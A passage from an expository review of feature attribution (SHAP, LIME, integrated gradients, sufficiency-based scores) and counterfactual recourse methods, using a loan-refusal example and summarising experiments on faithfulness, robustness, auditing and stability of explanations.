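Suppose that 90% of the population have sufficient income and 10% have a guarantor, while half still have a clean record. The average approval rate rises to 0.455, and the attributions change. One can also compare the applicant with a single person instead of a population, as in the table for two approved applicants.

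| Compared with | N | I | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population with each feature at 50% | −0.208 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Population with 90% sufficient income, 10% guarantors | −0.235 | −0.210 | −0.010 |
| Approved applicant with sufficient income, no guarantor | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Approved applicant with a guarantor, insufficient income | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The model and the refused applicant are the same in every row. The guarantor's score is almost zero in the second row because hardly anyone has a guarantor, so not having one barely distinguishes this applicant from others. But a guarantor and a clean record would still have secured the loan, so −0.01 doesn't mean that a guarantor would hardly help.

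All four rows are correct, but they use different comparisons. The first two explain why this applicant did worse than the average member of some population, and the last two explain why the applicant did worse than one particular person. If a lender publishes the scores without naming the comparison, the applicant cannot interpret them. The lender could also choose the comparison that attributes the result to the least embarrassing fact.

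### Features that carry the same information

When features depend on each other, there are two ways to average the model's output while fixing some features at the applicant's values. Marginal averaging draws the remaining features from the whole population. Conditional averaging draws them only from people who share the fixed values.

Suppose two features are always equal, both 1 for half the population and both 0 for the other half. The model outputs the first and ignores the second. For a person with both features at 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Under marginal averaging, setting the second feature has no effect, so the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. Under conditional averaging, setting the second feature to 1 leaves only people whose first feature is also 1. Either feature alone now raises the average to 1, so they split the 0.5 equally and each gets 0.25.

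Marginal averaging shows which inputs the model responds to, and conditional averaging shows what each fact reveals about the output. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) calls the choice between them a debate over being "true to the data" or "true to the model". Conditional attributions could mislead an investigator who wants to know whether a lender's formula uses an applicant's postcode, because a postcode that merely correlates with income would get a score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* describes marginal averaging as widely used.

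A drawback of the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible cases. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs the average of two features that are always equal. For every real person, this model gives the same output as one that uses only the first feature. Yet its marginal attributions are 0.25 and 0.25, while the other model's are 0.5 and 0. The models differ only on inputs that never occur, such as a first feature of 1 with a second of 0. The conditional attributions are the same for both models.

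Raskutti and colleagues list other value functions. A causal one measures how the average output would change if someone intervened to set a feature, including any effects on other features. Suppose a model uses only income, education raises income, and people with higher incomes are more likely to own cars. Education and car ownership both score zero under marginal attribution, but both get nonzero scores under conditional attribution. Under causal attribution, only education gets a nonzero score of the two, because giving someone a car doesn't raise their income.

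Another option is to measure how much each feature reduces the model's prediction error. For this approach, Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, adding X₁ does not improve the prediction. But X₁ still gets a positive Shapley value, because it helps in the sets of features that leave out X₃. A scientist who used this attribution to decide which measurements a study could drop would get the wrong answer. They conclude more generally that researchers should not swap attribution methods for one another, or compare their performance, unless the methods target the same notion of relevance.

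### Local linear fits and gradients

LIME computes attributions without Shapley values. It generates artificial cases around the applicant, queries the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to cases closer to the applicant. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

If LIME gave all eight rows of the credit table equal weight, the coefficients would be 3/4 for N and 1/4 each for I and G. If it used only the applicant's row and the three rows that differ from it in one feature, all the coefficients would be 0, because all four rows are refusals. The user therefore decides much of the answer by setting the size of the neighbourhood. Amoukou and Brunel point out that a good size is hard to choose when there are many features, that the usual way of generating cases ignores how features depend on each other, and that two runs can disagree because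 the cases are generated at random. They also cite a theoretical result that the coefficient of an important feature can become 0 when the user changes a single parameter.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. They need a model with smooth outputs, so we replace the lender's rule with the score N × (I + G − IG), which agrees with the rule whenever the features are 0 or 1. At the applicant's values, all three slopes are 0 because changing any one feature alone can't raise the score. The slopes are correct, but they don't help explain why the lender refused.

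Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a chosen baseline case x′ to the actual case x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

If the baseline is an ideal applicant with all three features at 1, integrated gradients gives −2/3 to N and −1/6 each to I and G. Shapley values computed against the same baseline are identical. Integrated gradients always gives 0 to a feature that the model ignores. But as Raskutti and colleagues note, a feature that the model uses can also get 0 if it raises the output on one part of the line and lowers it by the same amount on another.

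### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Shapley values can cancel out in the same way, and this is the basis of the main criticism of SHAP by researchers in logic-based explanation. Létoffé and colleagues use an example from their earlier paper *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). A model with two yes-or-no features outputs 1 whenever x₁=1. If x₁=0, it outputs −1/2 when x₂=0 and 3/2 when x₂=1. In the case to explain, both features are 1, so the output is 1. Because x₁=1 guarantees this output whatever the value of x₂, in logical terms {x₁} is the only sufficient reason and x₂ is irrelevant.

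| Features set to 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

These averages assume that all four combinations are equally likely. Adding x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, and adding it second lowers the average by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding the other feature first raises the average by 1/2, and adding it second changes nothing, so SHAP gives this irrelevant feature a value of 1/4, which is the whole gap between the prediction and the average.

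*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives an older example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up, from zero to seven. For honours students, the prediction is always one. For an honours student from a city who studies science, SHAP gives honours status a score of 0, the urban background 0.083, and the field of study −0.5, although only honours status matters to this prediction.

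The critics chose the outputs of such models to make the contributions cancel, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) acknowledge in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that the early examples could seem somewhat artificial. They then constructed models with continuous inputs and outputs and no sudden jumps, where the deciding feature still scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/2. This shows that the problem does not depend on whole-number outputs, but not how often it arises in models that people actually use. Similarly, Raskutti and colleagues show that cancellation is possible with causal Shapley values, but know of no work establishing that it is frequent.

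A feature's score can cancel to 0 only if the feature raises the average in some orders and lowers it in others. This cannot happen to the refused applicant in the credit example. Each of the three features can only help an application, and the applicant lacks all three, so every contribution is negative or zero.

A milder version of the problem appears under the lender's rule. Another applicant has sufficient income, a past default and no guarantor. The default alone determines the refusal, so income and the guarantor are irrelevant to it. With each feature at 50%, the SHAP scores are −10/24 for the default, +2/24 for the income and −1/24 for the missing guarantor. The default's score is by far the largest in magnitude, so the ranking is reasonable. But telling this applicant that the lack of a guarantor counted slightly against them would be misleading, because with the default on record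 a guarantor could not have helped.

Amoukou and Brunel make a related criticism of SHAP without using logic. Suppose a lender scores employees on salary and savings, and self-employed people on turnover and years in business. An employee with a small side business can get a non-zero SHAP score for its turnover, even though the employees' formula ignores it, because SHAP also averages over cases where the applicant's employment status is not fixed, and the self-employed formula applies in some of them. The error grows with the share of self-employed people in the population. LIME also has trouble with models of this kind.

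An alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse a model's predictions become without each feature. It then groups cases with similar results and gives each case its group's average. The method requires knowing the true outcomes, such as who repaid. It also measures how useful a feature is for accurate prediction, not how the lender's model reached a particular decision.

### What the scores were meant to measure

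A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values divide up a deviation from the average and do not test for sufficiency. In the two-feature model, the output of 1 is above the average of 3/4. Learning that x₂=1 raises the expected output, while learning that x₁=1 raises or lowers it depending on what is already known. The scores of 0 and 1/4 summarise this correctly. Likewise, the missing guarantor's score of −1/24 reflects that people without guarantors get fewer loans on average.

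Few detailed defences along these lines seem to have been published, but the critics have responded to the idea that attributions and sufficient reasons might measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still get 0, and that supporters had promised this would not happen. It quotes an influential 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

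Whether that promise is false depends on what "no influence" means. If it means that the feature never changes v, the promise is the null player property, and it is true. If it means that changing the feature would not have changed this prediction, the promise is false, because x₂ scores 1/4 in the two-feature model. Most people reading an explanation of their own case would probably assume the second meaning. Raskutti and colleagues stress that the null player property holds in only one direction, so a score of 0 does not show that a feature contributed nothing. They also stress that the meaning of "contributed" depends entirely on the value function.

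The critics are therefore right that SHAP scores cannot be used to rank the facts that settled a decision, but their examples do not show that SHAP divides the deviation from the average incorrectly. Marques-Silva takes a harder line, calling rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors "a myth" in a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

Some researchers outside the critics' group have accepted the point. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how much each database entry contributes to a query's answer, notes that SHAP violates the counterpart of a condition the paper considers very natural for databases. It suggests that its own measures, which also derive from the Shapley value, could be used in machine learning instead of SHAP.

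### Attributions based on sufficiency

The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the value function. In their version, a set of features has value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it is not. The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses, and a voter matters when their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

For the refused applicant in the credit example, N completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders, and I and G do so in one each. N therefore scores 2/3, and I and G score 1/6 each. For the applicant with sufficient income and a past default, N scores 1 and the other two features score 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores don't depend on how common each kind of applicant is, and they work even when the outputs are categories with no natural numerical values,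 such as types of disease, which can't be meaningfully averaged.

The scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 match the size of the attributions from the comparison with an ideal applicant because every feature in the lender's rule can only help the applicant. If some facts are held fixed and any change to the others can overturn the refusal, setting all the others to 1 will overturn it. When features can push a model's prediction either way, no single comparison case works like this in general. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) also regard attributions from a single baseline as inadequate.

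The repair loses some information. A set of facts that leads to refusal in all but one of a million possible cases is worth 0, the same as a set that gives no information about the outcome. The scores have no sign, so they can't show whether a fact helped or hurt the applicant. For numerical outputs, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as a different output.

Scores based on sufficiency also depend on the choice of index. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) uses other indices from voting theory, computed only from the sufficient reasons. The Deegan–Packel index gives each sufficient reason an equal share and splits it equally among the reason's features, so N gets 1/2 and I and G get 1/4 each. The Holler–Packel index counts how many reasons contain each feature, which gives all three the same score. The default counted four times as much as the low income,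 twice as much, or the same, depending on the index.

### Testing the repair against SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues implemented their repair in a program called nuSHAP. It draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution across them, using settings meant to keep the error of each score within 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. Proving sufficiency repeatedly would take too long for large models, so nuSHAP checks it on a sample of cases.

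The choice of sample can change the scores a lot. When one approved applicant is missing from the credit table, {I} and {N} both look sufficient, and the repaired scores are 1/2 for N, 1/2 for I and 0 for G, instead of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Such changes are more likely in samples with many features, because few cases match on even a handful of them, and a set can pass the test simply because the sample contains no case that could refute it. The claim by Marques-Silva and colleagues that nuSHAP is "guaranteed" not to mislead therefore holds for the sample but not for the model.

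The comparison of nuSHAP with SHAP covered 11 data sets, using 50 cases from each of the ten tables and 20 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Both programs used the same samples. The comparison measured how much their lists of the five most important features overlapped, with most of the weight on the top places. nuSHAP's scores have no sign, so the fairer comparison is probably the one that ranks SHAP's scores by size, ignoring sign. The last column below gives the average overlap expected between two random rankings, calculated from the weights and the number of features.

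| Data set | Features | Mean overlap with SHAP | Mean overlap, signs ignored | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
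| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores, which is fair for MNIST but overstates the result as a whole. The mean overlap ranges from 0.0 to 0.84, and on all ten tables it is higher than random rankings would produce. On spambase, a collection of emails, it is more than ten times higher. They are also surprised that no pair of rankings reached an overlap of 1, but some pairs probably did agree completely. If the measure stops after the fifth place, its weights add up to only 0.97, or 0.94 for the four features of iris, and these are exactly the highest overlaps they report overall and for iris.

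The disagreement is still considerable, especially with many features. On coil2000, the features SHAP ranks highest are usually not the ones that matter most for sufficiency according to nuSHAP. The MNIST result is harder to interpret because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so two methods could pick out the same stroke of a digit through entirely different pixels.

nuSHAP is fast enough to use. It took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per case on the tables and 49 seconds on MNIST, where SHAP took 281 seconds, although SHAP was faster on most of the smaller tables. The harder problem is that the experiment uses nuSHAP's ranking as the correct one. Where the two rankings differ, SHAP may be measuring something different, or nuSHAP's sample may lack cases that would have changed its ranking, and the overlap alone isn't enough to tell which.

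## Finding which changes would have reversed the decision

The refused applicant may care less about how much the past default counted than about what would have secured the loan. A counterfactual shows this with an altered version of the case that the model approves. Many such versions usually exist, so most methods look for the one closest to the original case, on the assumption that small changes are easier to understand and make.

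Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Given a case x and a desired output y′, they look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′),

where d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the real case. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

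### How the distance measure decides the answer

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, the changes they found depended heavily on how they measured the distance between the original and changed inputs.

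| Distance measure | Grade average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| (The student's real values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first measure treats one grade point as equal to one test point, although grades vary by a few points and test scores by dozens. It therefore yields a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure, which tends to leave most features unchanged and so keeps the explanation short. This measure divides each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance from the feature's median. For any yes-or-no feature on which more than half the population agree, that would mean dividing by zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa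 and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation instead.

In the credit example, the simplest distance is the number of changed features. By this measure, the two contrastive sets, {N, I} and {N, G}, give equally near counterfactuals, because each changes the past default and one other feature. To break the tie, the lender has to decide whether a higher income or a guarantor is harder to get, and the model contains no information about that.

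### Searching for the nearest case or proving it

The search by Wachter and colleagues improves x′ in small steps, so it can get stuck where every small step would make x′ worse, even though a better answer exists elsewhere. They therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. One query to the model is enough to confirm that this result is a counterfactual, but a nearer counterfactual may exist.

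Someone with full access to the model can prove that a counterfactual is the nearest by adding a distance limit to the solver's constraints. For example, the solver might find a counterfactual at distance 2 and prove that none exists at any smaller distance. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) mentions an earlier method that uses solvers to guarantee closeness in this way. Without such a guarantee, a person who gets the explanation may try to change more than the model requires.

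### From altered cases to possible actions

The nearest counterfactual may require someone to become younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search over actions instead:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

Here A(x) is the set of actions the person can take. Age is fixed, a degree can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. For linear models, they write the search as an integer program, in which the solver picks one permitted value for each feature so that the total score reaches the threshold at the lowest cost. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the lowest-cost action or a proof that no permitted action reaches the threshold.

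Suppose the lender's feature N records whether someone has ever defaulted. The applicant cannot change that, and {N} is a sufficient reason for the refusal, so the applicant has no recourse. In general, recourse is impossible exactly when the features a person cannot change are sufficient for the refusal, provided the person can change the others freely.

The lender could still truthfully write, "You would have been approved with a clean record and a guarantor." But an applicant who then looked for a guarantor would be wasting their time.

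Ustun and colleagues found the same problem in models they trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. Some people had no recourse because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest replacing it with a feature that records whether someone has defaulted recently. With that change, the applicant in the credit example could wait until the default no longer counted as recent and find a guarantor in the meantime.

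The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about simple models. Training the model to use fewer features had little effect on the error rate, but it removed features that people could change, and fewer people had recourse. Among those who still had it, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles relative to the population, up from 20.

### Proving that no action would help

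For more complex models, *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) lists the cases a person could reach and queries the model on each. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, the person has no recourse when the list is complete, and the method abstains when it is incomplete. The method needs only query access, and the same lists work for any model. But the features must be discrete, and the lists can grow exponentially with the number of features.

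Sometimes we can tell from a model's error rate, without querying the model, that an applicant has recourse. Suppose that, of the people in a data set who repaid their loans, 5% have feature values that the applicant could reach. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of those who repaid must approve at least one person in this group, so the applicant has recourse.

Kothari and colleagues used their lists to check DiCE, a well-known program that searches for counterfactuals without covering every possibility. They tested it on people refused by a boosted-tree model trained on HELOC, a home-equity loan dataset. For 42.1% of these people, DiCE proposed something impossible, such as values that cannot occur together. For another 21.1%, it found nothing although recourse existed. Only about 15% received an action they could take, although such an action existed for 77.7%.

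The remaining 22.3% had no recourse under this model. A random forest with about the same accuracy left 31.3% without recourse, so a lender could give more applicants recourse, with little change in accuracy, by choosing the first model. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report 53.1% for a boosted-tree model on the same data. Their figures for the other types of model match the earlier ones, so the difference probably comes from how they trained the boosted-tree model.

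When features are continuous or the lists are too long, an auditor can draw random feasible actions instead. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) calls a prediction fixed if a statistical test shows that less than a chosen share τ of feasible actions would change it. For τ = 1% and 95% confidence, 299 draws with no change are enough, by the same calculation as for the 300 queries earlier. A rare action may still change a prediction that passes this test, and a person needs only one that works.

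They applied this test to models that predict rearrest, using data on 29,400 defendants from New York State. Of those predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% would have kept that prediction even if they could clear their record of past arrests. To find the cause, they lifted one restriction at a time. Letting age at release or a record of drug abuse vary made the biggest difference, which suggests that the model relied on these features more than on criminal history for this group.

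### Reasons that people cannot act on

Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the principal reasons, and many pick the features with the highest attributions. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun propose scoring each feature by its responsiveness instead: the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that would get the person approved. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always leads to approval, and age scores 0 because it cannot be changed.

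They then used three public lending data sets to check lists of the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The table gives their results for logistic regression as percentages of the people refused.

| Data set | No recourse | One change is enough | Two or more changes needed | SHAP list: no feature helps on its own | LIME list: no feature helps on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
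| HELOC | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
| German credit | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 46.8 | 65.5 |

The HELOC figures understate SHAP's performance, because 59% of the people refused could not have reversed the decision by changing any single feature, so no list could have included one that would help. Among the other 41%, SHAP's lists included at least one helpful feature for just over half, and LIME's for fewer than a fifth. On the German data, SHAP's lists never included one, although about three-quarters of the people refused could have reversed the decision with a single change.

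Responsiveness scores can also mislead, because they don't distinguish people who need several changes at once from people whom no action could help. If the applicant's default can expire, for example, all three features still score 0 because the applicant needs two changes together. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun therefore suggest separating these cases and warning people who need more than one change.

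Knowing which feature to change may be useless without knowing the direction and amount. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. Another was using 99% of their available credit and would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. A person told only to "improve" either feature would probably change it in the wrong direction or by too much.

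### Changing an input and acting in the world

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others fixed, but when people change one input in real life, others often change too. Karimi and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, whose lender requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. If savings stay fixed, the salary has to rise to $100,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any extra salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, and a salary of $85,000 is enough.

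Such knock-on effects can also make the required change larger. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), a lender requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending stays fixed, income has to rise by 0.5. If each extra unit of income adds α units of spending, for instance through repayments on a larger mortgage, income has to rise by 1/(2(1 − α)). For α = 0.5 this is 1, twice the increase needed when spending is fixed. If α is 1 or more, no increase is enough.

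Causal recourse therefore searches for the set of actions that requires the least effort, and works out how those actions affect other features before applying the model. This requires knowing how the features influence each other. Wachter and colleagues left causality out because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and because people can use counterfactuals to spot errors in their data, and those errors don't follow causal rules. Their argument supports using counterfactuals to check data, but doesn't justify presenting them as advice.

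Plečko and colleagues also point out that even with a correct causal model, the outcome of a second attempt is uncertain because circumstances may change. A student who fails an exam and attends office hours before retaking it has the same ability the second time, but may have a different amount of sleep or stress. The researchers estimate the chance of success by modelling how strongly the two attempts are related, preferably using records of the same people before and after they acted.

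### Who chooses the counterfactual

Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and the provider usually decides which one a person sees. A lender that sells guarantor insurance might tell a rejected applicant that having a guarantor would have reversed the decision, but not that a higher income would have done so too. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call this "explanation hacking", a term from earlier work.

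Ustun and colleagues limit the provider's freedom by listing the easiest action for each combination of features that can reverse the decision. But such lists may be long, and they still depend on the provider's measure of difficulty. Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. This also helps people who suspect an error, because recourse assumes that the decision is valid and a challenge does not, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*. Limiting the number of tests matters to lenders, who may fear that outsiders will use the results to reconstruct a proprietary model.

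### When the model changes before the person reapplies

An applicant may need a year to follow the lender's advice, and by then the lender may have retrained the model. Robust methods look for counterfactuals that should still work after retraining, but different developers have tested their methods against different kinds of change. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four data sets, testing them all against the same eight kinds of change.

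One method, APΔS, guarantees with high probability that a counterfactual survives small random changes to a neural network's parameters. On breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived when the network was retrained on the same data from a different random starting point. The guarantee was correct but covered the mildest kind of change. Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of predictions on average, while retraining on a resampled data set altered 4.9%.

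RobX produced the most robust counterfactuals, with at least 99.4% surviving in every test. It moves each counterfactual towards a real approved case around which the model's output is stable. This puts the counterfactual farther from the applicant's current situation, so reaching it probably takes more effort. On HELOC, a stricter setting increased the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the counterfactuals noticeably more robust. None of the eight changes represented a recession or a new lending policy, so survival rates in practice could be much lower.

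Another approach is to require approval from every model that fits the data almost equally well. Such models can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate this set of models by an ellipsoid around the best one. For a linear model with coefficients θ̂, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a case x is

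θ̂ᵀx − √( 2ε xᵀH⁻¹x ),

where ε is the permitted loss of fit and H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the coefficients change. If this score reaches the approval threshold, all models in the ellipsoid approve the case. The safety margin is largest for cases that depend on coefficients the data leave uncertain, so the method favours changes whose effect is well established. For neural networks, however, the proof lets only the last layer vary, whereas retraining normally changes every layer.

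Other work offers similar guarantees. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a bound for model changes of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes work on random forests that bounds the probability that a counterfactual remains valid despite the randomness of retraining. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed and Khotanlou, 2026) puts 27 recourse methods into one framework and checks whether each method's published claims can be reproduced.

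Lenders can also consider recourse when they train the model. With the method in *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), a lender sets a target for the share of refused people who should have a manageable way to get approved. While building a boosted-tree model, the program tracks a set of manageable changes for each person in the training data and a lower bound on the score those changes would produce. If the bound is above the approval threshold, the person has certified recourse. After each tree, the program gives recourse more weight if the certified share is below the target and less if it is above.

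The bound can miss recourse that exists, so a person without a certificate may still have a way to get approved. Before deployment, the lender therefore searches for working actions on a separate sample and keeps a model only if it is statistically confident that a large enough share of people have one. In simulated deployments with a target of 70%, this succeeded in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for the earlier method RABIT. The guarantee holds for one fixed model and for new applicants who resemble the sample. A lender that retrains would have to repeat the check. It could protect people already following its advice by promising to honour that advice for a fixed period, whatever the new model predicts.

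## Checking whether an explanation can be relied on

An applicant who spends a year following a lender's advice relies on the explanation behind it. The applicant could first check whether the explanation is true of the model, whether generating it again would give the same result, whether the lender chose it from several, and whether it implies anything about other cases.

### Is it true of the model?

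One query to the model can confirm a counterfactual, and one person who shares the stated facts but gets a different decision refutes a sufficient reason. An attribution is harder to test, because a statement such as "low income counted for −0.08" does not imply any particular output for any other case.

Researchers therefore often use deletion tests, in which they replace the features with the highest attributions with neutral values and measure how much the output changes. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested six models that use 47 features to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea. Replacing SHAP's five highest-ranked features with their averages changed the predicted probability of air transport by a mean of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and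 4.7 for five random features. An average is an unrealistic value for a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the destination is Zambia. But the gap was similar when the researchers drew the replacements from real values, with changes of 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features.

Comparison with random features is a weak test, however. Most of the 47 features hardly matter to any of the models, so a ranking could do better than a random one even with the important features in the wrong order. The rankings also summarise many shipments, so the test cannot show that the explanation of any single prediction is right.

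Deletion tests can also miss features that matter only in combination. If we replace any one of the refused applicant's three facts with an ideal applicant's value for that fact, the model still refuses the application, so a test that deletes one feature at a time shows no effect for any of them. Yet Shapley values computed against the same ideal applicant give the past default four times the weight of either of the other two facts.

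*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this problem for the notices that lenders send to refused applicants. One way to write such a notice is to group related features into factors, use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved profile among the factors, and name the factors with the largest shares. The paper constructs a test of faithfulness that ranks notices of a given length in the same order as these Shapley values do. A lender that wrote its notices this way and checked them with this test would always find them the most faithful, while a different test might rank other notices higher. A claim that an explanation is "faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

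### What an auditor can check without the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how well an outsider could check a company's explanations in bulk. They treat the explanation of a case x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside R. For Anchors, R is a box and g gives the same answer everywhere in it. For LIME, g is linear. An explanation's error is the share of cases in R where g disagrees with f, much like the error ε that Blanc and colleagues use.

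The auditor sees the model's decision and explanation for each case in a random sample, and wants to estimate how many explanations have an error above some tolerance. A consumer group could collect such a sample by pooling letters from applicants.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall in its region. Such cases are easy to find for a rule that covers half of all applicants. If the region covers one applicant in a million, an auditor with 10,000 letters has about a 1% chance of finding even one other case in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many regions does not solve the problem. The number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With far fewer cases, for any auditing method there is some model and explainer for which it gives a wrong estimate at least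 a third of the time. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, which roughly matches this lower limit's dependence on λ.

The region an explanation covers can become very small when there are many features. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the population lies on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the ball's population or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the whole population. With 20 features, that upper limit is about one person in 1.2 billion. The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. Their framework does not cover SHAP because SHAP scores define neither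 a region nor a rule to check.

They conclude that a third-party auditor needs more access, such as the model's parameters or the training data, but do not specify exactly what kind. Part of the difficulty is having to wait for random cases to land in the right region. An auditor with query access could construct cases inside it, and about 300 would be enough to bound one explanation's error, as calculated earlier. But the auditor would have to trust the company to answer with the same model it uses for customers.

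### Is it stable?

Explainers that rely on random samples can produce different explanations for the same model and the same person. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) illustrates this with a neural network, trained on German credit data, that refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. Repeated runs of SHAP can highlight different facts about her. The same could happen to the refused applicant in our credit example. Low income and the missing guarantor have exactly equal SHAP scores, so if a program estimates the scores from samples, chance decides which one it lists second.

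Explanations can also change with how a feature is recorded. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations before and after grouping exact ages into bands. In all six conditions tested, grouping changed the SHAP score for age by more than rerunning SHAP did, with median ratios from 2.4 to 59. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but in some conditions up to 94% had a large change in SHAP scores with no change of class. The most important feature usually stayed the same. By contrast, in the experiments on repeated runs, the scores looked stable overall but the top features changed. A recipient therefore cannot safely assume that either the sizes of the scores or the order of the features will stay the same.

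Retraining the model can change explanations even more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results from 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Two features, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped in 48% of comparisons between models, which is close to chance. The paper gives a proof, formalised in the language Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are this closely related. Each training run may rely more on either feature, so a ranking that follows the model will change between runs, and one that stays fixed will be wrong about some of the models. The remaining option is to give up completeness and leave the two features unranked.

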